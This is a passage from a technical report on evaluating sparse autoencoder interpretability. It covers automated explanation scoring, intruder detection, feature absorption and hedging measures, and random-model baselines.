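The second row assumes that the strongest firings of both latents are all correct. Testing only on these would make B look perfect, while testing only on its faint firings would make it look little better than chance. Paulo and colleagues avoid both extremes by ranking a latent's activations by strength and sampling ten from each tenth. SAEBench's mix favors B much more, because only four of the 14 texts activate the latent and two of those contain its strongest firings. The 0.97 figure assumes that the other two are as reliable as the stronger half of B's firings.

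Silent texts that closely resemble the concept would expose more of A's gaps. In the fifth row, the silent tokens come from passages in which half of all tokens carry the concept. A's score falls by about 0.20 and B's by about 0.05, though A still scores higher. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some scoring methods need refinement, particularly in how researchers choose the silent texts.

Near misses still come only from texts where the latent doesn't activate, so they can't directly measure recall. The last row uses tokens chosen without regard to the latent's activations, and there B scores far higher.

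### Testing descriptions for false alarms and misses

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, taken from the roughly 1,700 in the OpenAI study with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them in sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron fired on them. Conversely, the team searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them.

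Huang and colleagues found that, on average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the neurons' firings. In this report's terms, recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as the classifier and the neuron's firing as the truth. The average F1 was 0.56. One neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

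These were among the best-scoring 0.6% of all neurons, so a high simulation score did not guarantee an accurate description. Within this group, the simulation score and F1 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.1. But the neurons had been selected for high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation. Latents may also be easier to describe than neurons, so the 0.56 cannot be assumed to apply to dictionaries.

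Huang and colleagues explain the high scores with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". A test with five top passages and five random ones can reveal the error only if "2001" appears in a random passage. If a share *s* of passages contain it, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - s)^5 \approx 5s$$

With *s* at 0.1%, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time. A test with 100 random silent texts would include "2001" about 10% of the time, but even then a single error would usually lower the score by only half a percentage point.

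### Scores that need no description

Sometimes a test contains clues to the answers. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and descriptions of their latents, stores the results of fuzzing tests. Chen reconstructed the marks in 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 latents from GPT-2. Excerpts where the latent was silent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 where it fired.

A rule that only counted marks, without using the text or the description, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on firing and silent excerpts) of 0.969. The language models that had served as judges reached 0.838. The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks on the silent excerpts, but a version without that information still reached 0.905.

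This clue does not seem to have affected the judges' scores much. When Chen gave firing and silent excerpts the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score barely changed. Chen concludes that the level of a score on such tests gives little information about the description, but does not find that published rankings of latents or dictionaries are wrong.

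Giving the judge descriptions of the wrong latents tests more directly whether a score depends on what the descriptions say. Chen did this with simulation on new excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in them. A commercial model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right descriptions and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones, so that score did depend on what the descriptions said.

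### Bad description, weak judge or poor latent

A low score can come from a problem with the description, the judge or the latent. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a latent's strongest activations were specific but fitted its weaker ones poorly, while descriptions based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be useful. Using a stronger model to write the descriptions made less difference. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a person all scored similarly.

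Some descriptions are too vague to test fairly. Huang and colleagues quote the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions in the OpenAI study contain the phrase "related to". A judge has to guess what such a phrase covers, and a wrong guess lowers the score even if the neuron is perfectly consistent.

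Smaller judges gave lower scores to the same descriptions. Tian and colleagues also looked at latents that reliably fired on new texts resembling their examples but had low explanation scores. Most of these latents seemed interpretable when the team read their texts, which suggests the automated scoring was at fault. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that choices in the scoring pipeline affected scores more than the design of the dictionary did.

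A meaningful latent can score low even when the description and the judge are good. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that fires where the next word is likely to be about reputation. The texts before that point have little else in common, and the latent's detection score was only 0.6. Its effect on the model's output was much easier to describe.

Using several scores can help separate these causes. *FADE* (2025) combines four, including one for the latent's effect on the model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses the same four and explains how they work. To measure clarity, a language model writes new texts from the description, and the score is higher if they activate the latent more than random texts do. To measure purity, a judge rates how well existing texts fit the description, and the score is higher if the ratings separate texts that activate the latent from texts that don't. High clarity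 with low purity suggests that the description is correct but the latent also fires on other things. Low clarity is harder to interpret, since either the description is wrong or the latent misses cases it should cover.

### Finding the odd one out

Another way to rule out a bad description is to test the latent without one. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, count a latent as interpretable if a person can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if they can't put the difference into words. In their test, called intruder detection, a judge sees five excerpts and has to pick the intruder. Four excerpts activate the latent at a similar strength, and the intruder activates some other latent instead. The firing tokens are highlighted in the four, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. A judge who guessed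 at random would be right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose judged 105 latents from a small language model themselves. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four excerpts were among the latent's strongest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their own scores correlated with each other at 0.87, but on only 40 latents with three to five trials each. Llama 3.1 8B, a weak judge, did poorly here too, finding the intruder only 27% of the time.

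Dropping the description did not clearly improve agreement with people. In one comparison on the same 105 latents, a language model's intruder detection scores had a correlation of 0.75 with human intruder detection scores. The correlation was 0.77 for fuzzing, which uses a description, and 0.48 for detection. Detection's lower correlation may be partly because it doesn't mark particular tokens for the judge, as fuzzing and intruder detection do.

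Intruder detection has the same weakness as a balanced explanation score. The judge sees only excerpts on which the latent fires and an intruder that rarely contains the concept, so the cases the latent misses hardly affect the result. A judge that recognizes the concept and guesses among the excerpts that lack it would find the intruder about 97% of the time for latent A but only a little over 40% of the time for latent B, again the reverse of their order by F1.

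Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the test to see whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four were among the strongest and one among the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If each latent responded to a single concept regardless of strength, weak and strong examples would look alike and the result would be close to chance, which is 20%. When most of the excerpts were weak, Llama did no better than chance. This fits the view that strong activations share a clear theme and weak ones are more varied.

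### Where to set the pass mark

Researchers often want to know how many of a dictionary's latents are interpretable, which requires a pass mark. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied intruder detection to 141 latents from a model that predicts protein structures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 24 to 54 trials per latent. They counted a latent as interpretable if the judge found the intruder at least half the time. Their code also records whether the judge did significantly better than chance, which is a weaker criterion. At the median of 42 trials, a latent would meet it with about 14 correct answers, an accuracy of one third.

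| Study | Pass mark | Latents that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Jedryszek and Crook | Accuracy of at least 50% | 17 of 141 (12%) |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Significantly better than chance | 61 of 141 (43%) |
| Paulo and Belrose, human judges | Accuracy above 80% | About one third |
| Paulo and Belrose, human judges | Accuracy of at least 30% | About six in seven |

Changing the criterion from a 50% mark to beating chance more than triples the number of protein latents counted as interpretable, even though the latents, the texts and the judge's answers stay the same. Both criteria are valid. Beating chance shows that a latent's examples have something in common, while a 50% mark requires the pattern to be fairly consistent. Latent B, at a little over 40%, would usually beat chance but miss the 50% mark.

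A strict mark can exclude a latent whose description has some independent support. One of the protein latents scored 0.42, below the 50% mark, and its description linked it to places where proteins bind zinc. Jedryszek and Crook checked this link against an independent database of protein annotations. Among the two kinds of amino acid most likely to be relevant, the latent fired several times more often at zinc-binding sites than elsewhere.

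Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a simple rule that picked the intruder using only the types of the highlighted amino acids. The rule was right 36% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. Most passes therefore show only that a latent tends to fire on the same type of amino acid. When they tested the 17 descriptions, every claim about the type of amino acid held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about its context did.

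The judge's settings can matter as much as the pass mark. Jedryszek and Crook first tried the task on 20 controls, each a detector for one type of amino acid. When they limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, it found the intruder 17% of the time, no better than guessing. With a limit of 512 tokens, it succeeded 97% of the time. Without this check, they might have concluded that almost none of the latents were interpretable.

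A pass mark chosen for one score may also be meaningless for another. Paulo and Belrose required more than 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection when they selected latents for training a cheaper scoring model. On a balanced test, where guessing scores 0.5, that threshold excludes many latents, though latent B would narrowly pass at 0.72. On SAEBench's test, every latent would pass even if the judge answered "no" to every text.

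## What do absorption measures catch, and do they agree?

Automated explanation scores barely reflect the cases a latent misses, and F1 counts those misses but doesn't show why they happen. Absorption measures test for one cause. Suppose a latent fires on words starting with L, such as "lamp" and "letter", but not on "lion". If a lion latent fires there instead, and also supplies the information that the word starts with L, the lion latent has absorbed part of the more general latent's function.

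Researchers measure absorption in two main ways. One tests whether the model relies on a substitute latent, and the other calculates how much of the concept's direction comes from latents other than the main one. Both show more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, but they gave conflicting results when a researcher tried them on capitalization instead of spelling.

### A word that its letter latent skips

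*A is for Absorption* gave the problem its name. In one of its examples, from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the team set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much less the model favored the correct letter. Zeroing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, which disappeared when they first removed the "starts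 with S" component from the latent's direction.

Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting. Another dictionary had one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital "L". A person can find both latents and state the rule that separates them, but no simple rule would predict that the S latent fails to fire on "short".

### Why the sparsity penalty favors absorption

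Absorption arises when one feature implies another, as "the word is 'short'" implies "the word starts with S". If the directions of the general and specific features are orthogonal unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$, the model's activation is $f_1$ when only the general feature is present and $f_1 + f_2$ when both are. *A is for Absorption* considers two latents. Latent 1 adds $f_1$ to the reconstruction, and latent 2 adds $f_2 + \delta f_1$, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption).

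| Activation | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 1 − δ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so only the sparsity penalty can favor one value over another. If a share $p_{10}$ of inputs has the general feature alone and a share $p_{11}$ has both, the average sum of activations is

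$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This sum falls as δ rises. In the study's toy experiment, the general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The sum is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore pushes δ toward 1, where latent 1 never fires when the specific feature is present.

This calculation lets latent 2's direction grow longer than one unit, which designers usually prevent. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the length fixed, so latent 2 has to fire more strongly, at √2 under full absorption. The sum is then about 0.27, still less than 0.30.

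TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, but they favor absorption too. Jin and colleagues point out that full absorption represents $f_1 + f_2$ with one active latent instead of two, so another latent can be active and reduce the reconstruction error.

Absorption is often only partial. In another toy experiment, where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, latent 1 fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. The two standard measures of absorption differ in whether they count this weak firing as a success or a partial failure.

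### Testing whether the model uses a substitute

The original measure gives the model a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", after a few worked examples, so that the next token reveals which letter the model has in mind. The procedure for each letter has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to detect the letter from the model's activations on the word.
2. Choose the main latents. Start with the latent that best predicts the letter, and add another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
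3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fire. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much removing each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score of the other letters.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

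The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Step 2 separates splitting from absorption with a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Suppose the first main latent never fires by mistake and covers 80% of the letter's words, for an F1 of 0.89. A second latent must cover about another 5% of the words to raise F1 by the required 0.03. A latent that covers another 6% joins the main latents, and its words count as covered, while one that covers another 4% may count as an absorber even if it works in the same way. The team reports that any cutoff from 0.01 to 0.05 detects splitting well.

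The measure is deliberately conservative. It counts a word only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single substitute dominates, so it misses partial absorption and absorption split between two substitutes. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, the model in most of the experiments. By about layer 18, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it gives its answer, so removing a latent at the word no longer changes the answer.

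Even so, the team found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and the affected letters varied widely between dictionaries. Dvořák (2026), in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reproduced the effect of L0 on Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, where the rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445.

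These rates probably understate how often a letter latent fails on ordinary text. The test words come from the model's vocabulary, and each counts once, no matter how common it is. A dictionary is more likely to have a separate latent for a common word than for a rare one, so absorbed words may make up a larger share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary.

### Dividing the concept's direction among latents

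SAEBench uses a different measure, which works at every layer and includes partial absorption. Karvonen and colleagues train the probe and choose the main latents in the same way, but they replace ablation with a calculation on the latents' directions.

Let *p* be the probe's direction, scaled to unit length. For each word that the probe classifies correctly, they calculate how far the model's activation extends along *p*. Each active latent contributes part of this amount, equal to its activation times the component of its direction along *p*. If the main latents together contribute less than the full amount, the word's absorption score is

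$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

where *M* is the main latents' contribution and *A* is the total from other latents that contribute a positive amount. If the main latents contribute the full amount or more, the score is 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues report 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.

The procedure has settings that can limit *A* to a few latents pointing clearly toward the probe, or require those latents to contribute a minimum share. The defaults impose no restriction, so any number of other latents can count, however small their contributions.

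This can produce a score above zero when no latent has replaced the main one. Suppose the activation extends 10 units along *p*, and the main latent contributes 9. Forty unrelated latents contribute 0.05 each, or 2 in total, and several others contribute −1 in total. The score is 2/(2 + 9), or 0.18, because the calculation leaves out the negative contributions. If the main latent had contributed 10.1 units, the score would have been 0. Small overlaps like these are normal when a dictionary has many more directions than dimensions.

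A dictionary with a high L0 has more active latents and therefore more of these overlaps, which should raise its absorption score. Karvonen and colleagues found lower absorption at higher L0, so this flaw can't explain the trend. Absorption also got worse with width in every design they tested, though only slightly for Matryoshka dictionaries.

On Pythia-160M, absorption and several other metrics showed quite different patterns, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling poorly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reduces this problem by leaving out letters where the probe's F1 is 0.6 or less. It also extends the SAEBench measure from first letters to families of concepts.

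### The capitalization test

Almost everything researchers know about absorption comes from spelling tasks. Dvořák ran both kinds of measure on another property, whether a token is capitalized.

The projection measure flagged about 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the probe's. The ablation measure found no absorption in 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on Gemma 2 9B. On spelling, the projection measure gave 0.53 and the ablation measure gave 0.045 at the same layer of the 9B model.

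Dvořák considered two ordinary explanations for the zeros, and the evidence is against both. The first is that the model is bad at the task, so removing a latent has little effect on its answers. But Gemma 2 9B identified capitalization with 91% accuracy, and when Dvořák made the spelling task harder, lowering accuracy to about 90%, the ablation measure still gave absorption rates of roughly 0.017 to 0.035. The second is that the measure failed at that layer, which its result on spelling there rules out. If the true rate for capitalization were 0.017, the chance of finding no cases in 273 independent tokens would be about 1%.

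Dvořák concludes that the projection measure over-reports absorption for capitalization. Capitalization is common and correlated with many other features, so a dictionary may spread it over several latents. One of them can then contribute more of the probe's direction than the others, even if the model doesn't rely on it as a substitute.

That is plausible, but the ablation measure could also be missing some absorption. It requires one latent's effect to exceed the next largest by a fixed amount, while Dvořák's projection measure requires only a high enough ratio of the dominant latent's contribution to the others'. A substitute latent with a real but small effect on the answer could therefore pass the projection measure and fail the ablation measure. Nobody has shown which measure is right about capitalization.

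The evidence is also thin. The confidence intervals for 12% and 3% overlap slightly. Dvořák had enough data for only one property besides spelling, because the others had 9 to 33 tokens each. All the results come from one family of models and one type of dictionary.

The test also used a stricter version of the projection measure than SAEBench's default. Dvořák flagged a token only when a single latent dominated, whereas SAEBench adds up the contributions of all other latents. The 12% therefore can't be compared directly with published SAEBench scores, and the default measure might give a higher figure.

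Even on spelling, where both measures detect absorption, their rates differ. Dvořák varied how accurately the model named first letters. As accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed at about 0.60. The ablation rate therefore depends partly on the prompt and the model's ability, even when the dictionary stays the same.

### Low absorption does not mean good coverage

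A latent can miss many cases without any other latent absorbing them. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied a version of the first-letter test to small dictionaries and also found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. But in ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. These dictionaries had no latent for the letter, so someone who looked only at the absorption rate could mistake them for good ones.

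Latent A from the earlier example, which misses 70% of its concept's tokens, could therefore have a high absorption rate or a rate of zero, depending on what the other latents do on the tokens A misses.

Both measures examine only words that carry the letter, so false alarms don't directly affect either score. If the main latent for S fired on every word, the ablation measure would find no absorption, because that latent would never be silent. This matters for comparisons across L0 because *A is for Absorption* found that letter latents in high-L0 dictionaries tend to have high recall but low precision. Such dictionaries do well on absorption partly because their latents fire more readily.

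*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) studies whether a dictionary still works after pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights to make it more efficient to run. The paper uses the absorption score to check both for latents that go silent when they should fire and for latents that fire when they shouldn't. The score can detect some failures of the first kind, for 26 letters, but it is a poor test for the second.

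### Hedging: blending instead of skipping

Making a dictionary narrower reduces absorption, since a dictionary without a lion latent has nothing to absorb "lion". But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrowing creates a different problem, which they call hedging. A dictionary with too few latents to represent two correlated features separately tends to mix part of one into the latent for the other.

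The features from the absorption example show how it works. The general feature $f_1$ appears alone on 20% of inputs and together with $f_2$ on 5%, but now the dictionary has only one latent. Let θ be the angle by which the latent's direction turns from $f_1$ toward $f_2$. If the latent always fires at the best strength for its direction, the average squared error is

$$0.20\sin^2\theta + 0.05(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

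A latent that represents only $f_1$ has θ = 0 and an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when θ is about 13 degrees and the latent contains about 0.24 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$. This fits the dictionary that Chanin and colleagues trained, where the latent was about a quarter as similar to $f_2$ as to $f_1$. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because $f_2$ never appears without $f_1$, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often.

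| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Gets worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Requires | One feature that implies another | Any correlation between features |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Effect on the general latent | Skips some specific cases | Mixes in part of the specific feature |

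To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, those parts should move into the new latents. The old directions shifted in this way at every width, even 65,536 latents, but much more in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer.

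An absorption measure can't detect hedging, and hedging may even improve the score. Absorption makes the general latent respond less when the specific feature is present, while hedging makes it respond more. A "starts with L" latent that has some "lion" mixed into it is more likely to fire on "lion", so the word is less likely to count as absorbed. But the latent's direction no longer represents only "starts with L", which probably makes it worse for detecting that feature and for changing the model's behavior.

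Reconstruction error doesn't reveal hedging either. When *SynthSAEBench* made the features in its artificial data more strongly correlated, dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, but probes on their latents had a slightly lower F1. One would expect this if latents mix correlated features.

### Why Matryoshka dictionaries do well

In a Matryoshka dictionary, each nested group of latents has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. If a general latent in the smallest group didn't fire on "lion" because a specific latent in a larger group did, the smallest group's reconstruction would suffer. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these dictionaries had much lower absorption than other designs at an L0 of 40, but slightly worse reconstruction. They also had the best absorption scores in SAEBench.

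Chanin and colleagues argue that some of this gain comes with more hedging, since the smallest group is in effect a very narrow dictionary. To balance the two problems, they gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model, one setting made the two effects nearly cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, they cut the weight by a quarter at each step down in group size. The resulting design did better than both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka designs on several other benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. However, they show that a single weight can't always remove both problems for every feature.

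Jin and colleagues penalize pairs of latents that have similar directions and are both active within a batch of training examples. They prove that the penalty discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked, and report that it doesn't make reconstruction worse.

Whether Matryoshka training reduces absorption also depends on what the word means. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for nearly the reverse situation, in which a dictionary has a latent for "fruit" but none for apples, bananas or pears. Suppose *k* kinds of fruit are present at once, each active latent costs λ, and α is the size of the part of each fruit's direction that the others don't share. Separate latents cost λ*k* and leave no error. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The single latent is therefore cheaper when

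$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two fruits present, the threshold is 2α². Zhang and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training lowers it to α², because the smallest group already contains the fruit latent and the benefit of each specific latent has to offset its own penalty. Their experiments on artificial data were consistent with this. In this sense, Matryoshka dictionaries lose specific features more easily, although their general latents miss fewer cases.

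### How an absorbed latent can earn a high explanation score

Recall barely affects a balanced explanation score when the concept is rare, so a latent can score close to 1 even if more specific latents have absorbed half of its cases.

The absorbing latent can score well too, because "fires on the word 'short'" accurately predicts when latent 1085 fires. But the description leaves out that the latent also carries the information that the word starts with S, and the test doesn't measure what a latent adds to the reconstruction. Both latents would seem to have clear, accurate descriptions, yet someone who removed the "short" latent to study the word's meaning would also remove information about its spelling.

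Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test could catch some absorbed cases, but only if the language model happened to include them in its new texts. A more reliable check needs an independent list of the concept's cases. The model's vocabulary provides this list for first letters, but no such list exists for most descriptions that language models write.

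## How well do random directions and raw neurons score?

A dictionary that learned nothing might still detect a concept with 70% accuracy on a balanced test, especially if it has tens of thousands of latents and the researcher reports only the best one. Scores therefore need to be compared with a baseline. In experiments on images and board games, some metrics clearly separated trained dictionaries or models from random ones, and others did not.

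Researchers can build a baseline by randomizing the language model, randomizing part of the dictionary, or scoring the model's own neurons without a dictionary. A random model shows whether a score reflects anything the model learned. A random dictionary shows whether the score depends on the dictionary's training, and comparing against raw neurons shows whether the dictionary scores any better than they do.

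### The best of many random latents

Suppose a dictionary has *L* latents that fire at random, with no connection to the concept, and a researcher has *n* labeled examples. The correlation between one latent and the concept will rarely be exactly zero in this sample. It roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√*n*, so with 100 examples it is typically about 0.1 away from zero. The chance that it exceeds some value *t* is at most about $e^{-nt^2/2}$, and the expected number of latents above *t* is at most about

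$$L\,e^{-nt^2/2}$$

The best latent's correlation is roughly the value of *t* at which this number falls to 1:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{n}}$$

| Labeled examples | 4,000 latents | 65,000 latents | 1 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The formula's estimates are slightly too high. With 100 examples, a more exact calculation gives an average of about 0.35 for 4,000 latents and 0.41 for 65,000. The number of examples matters much more than the number of latents, which affects the result only through its logarithm.

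If the concept is present in half of the examples and a latent fires on half of them, a correlation of 0.41 means an accuracy of about 0.70. So a researcher testing 4,000 meaningless latents on 100 examples may well find one that seems fairly good at detecting the concept.

Statisticians call this spurious correlation. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, illustrate it with data on gene activity in 90 people. They used a standard method to choose 25 of 47,292 measurements to predict one gene's activity, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the real values. They point out that this figure means little unless it is compared with the best fit that unrelated data would give.

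Their theory also covers combinations of variables. With 1,000 examples, the best of 4,000 random latents has an absolute correlation of about 0.12 with the concept, and the best combination of five of them reaches about 0.25. Probes on several latents and groups of latents therefore need a higher baseline than single latents do.

The latents of a real dictionary are not independent of each other, so they have fewer separate chances to match. This may not lower the best score expected by chance very much. When Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables and made half of them strongly correlated, the highest correlations that arose by chance did not change greatly.

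Testing on new examples removes this kind of luck. If a researcher chooses a random latent on one set of examples and scores it on another, its expected correlation on the second set is zero. SAEBench's sparse probing test works this way, so spurious correlation in the sample can't explain a high score on it.

### Random latents that read real activations

A latent with a random direction can still score above chance on new examples if it is computed from a model's activations. The activations contain information about the concept, and a random direction usually picks up a little of it.

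Suppose the activations vary equally in all *m* dimensions of the space, and the output of a linear probe has a correlation of ρ with the concept. A random direction at an angle θ to the probe's then has a correlation of ρ cos θ. The best cosine among *L* random directions follows the earlier formula with *m* in place of *n*:

$$\cos\theta_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{m}}$$

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to the probe would have a cosine of only about 0.10 with it, so even the best random latent would be a poor detector.

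However, real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 dimensions, the best random latent would have about 0.47 times the probe's correlation. More examples would not reduce this figure, because the latent does carry some information about the concept. A random dictionary can therefore do well on properties that affect the activations strongly, such as the language of a text.

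### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model and trained the dictionaries normally. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK dictionaries on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
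- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals
- a model with random weights everywhere except in the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back
- the model as it was before training began
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared

A language model described 100 latents from each dictionary, and a judge tested the descriptions by fuzzing. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were also often closer to each other on reconstruction measures than either was to the control. In a smaller set of experiments, training the dictionaries on ten times as much text gave similar results.

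The control shows why a random model can score well. In a model with random weights, the word "the" is still represented by the same input vector each time. Random layers change that vector but preserve much of the information about which word it came from, so a dictionary can learn a latent that fires on "the". The description "fires on the word 'the'" is then correct and scores well. In the control, the vector for "the" changes at every appearance, so the dictionary has no stable pattern to learn.

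Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations spread across different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, which suggests that many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The control had a high spread throughout, so a high value alone does not show that a latent is abstract.

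Among small models, random ones scored noticeably worse than trained ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues' result therefore applies to the larger models, where researchers most need automated scores, but not to the small ones.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve. If each input vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of a few new directions, and a dictionary can be trained to find those instead. Second, random layers may create some of the sparsity. In a toy experiment, dictionaries represented the outputs of a random two-layer network more sparsely than its inputs, even when the inputs were random noise. They found some support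 for both explanations and did not determine which matters more.

They argue that a high average explanation score doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. They do not conclude that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing beyond what random models provide.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) began with artificial data, where they could compare latents with the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data.

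A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8. By the formula above, the best of 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.40, so a random direction is very unlikely to pass this cutoff.

| Design | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, frequencies vary |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | about 0.1% | 7–9% |
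| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features' frequencies varied, the dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the true features, even though all four seemed to work reasonably well when judged by reconstruction alone.

The recovered features were mostly the most common ones. Feature frequencies in this test ranged from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Under that distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature appearances, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If the recovered features were exactly the most common ones, TopK would have found fewer than half the features but covered nearly all of their appearances. The low recovery rates are therefore more worrying for someone who wants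 a complete list of features than for someone who wants to describe most of what happens on an average input.

The contrast between TopK and BatchTopK is harder to explain because the two designs are similar. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed limit for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also recovered features best when they repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, which has correlated features. This advantage did not appear on real activations, where partly random TopK dictionaries remained competitive with trained ones.

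### Freezing part of the dictionary

On real models, nobody can count recovered features, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how much a dictionary's scores depend on what it learns. They built three baselines by restricting either the encoder, which determines when latents fire, or the decoder, which contains their directions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
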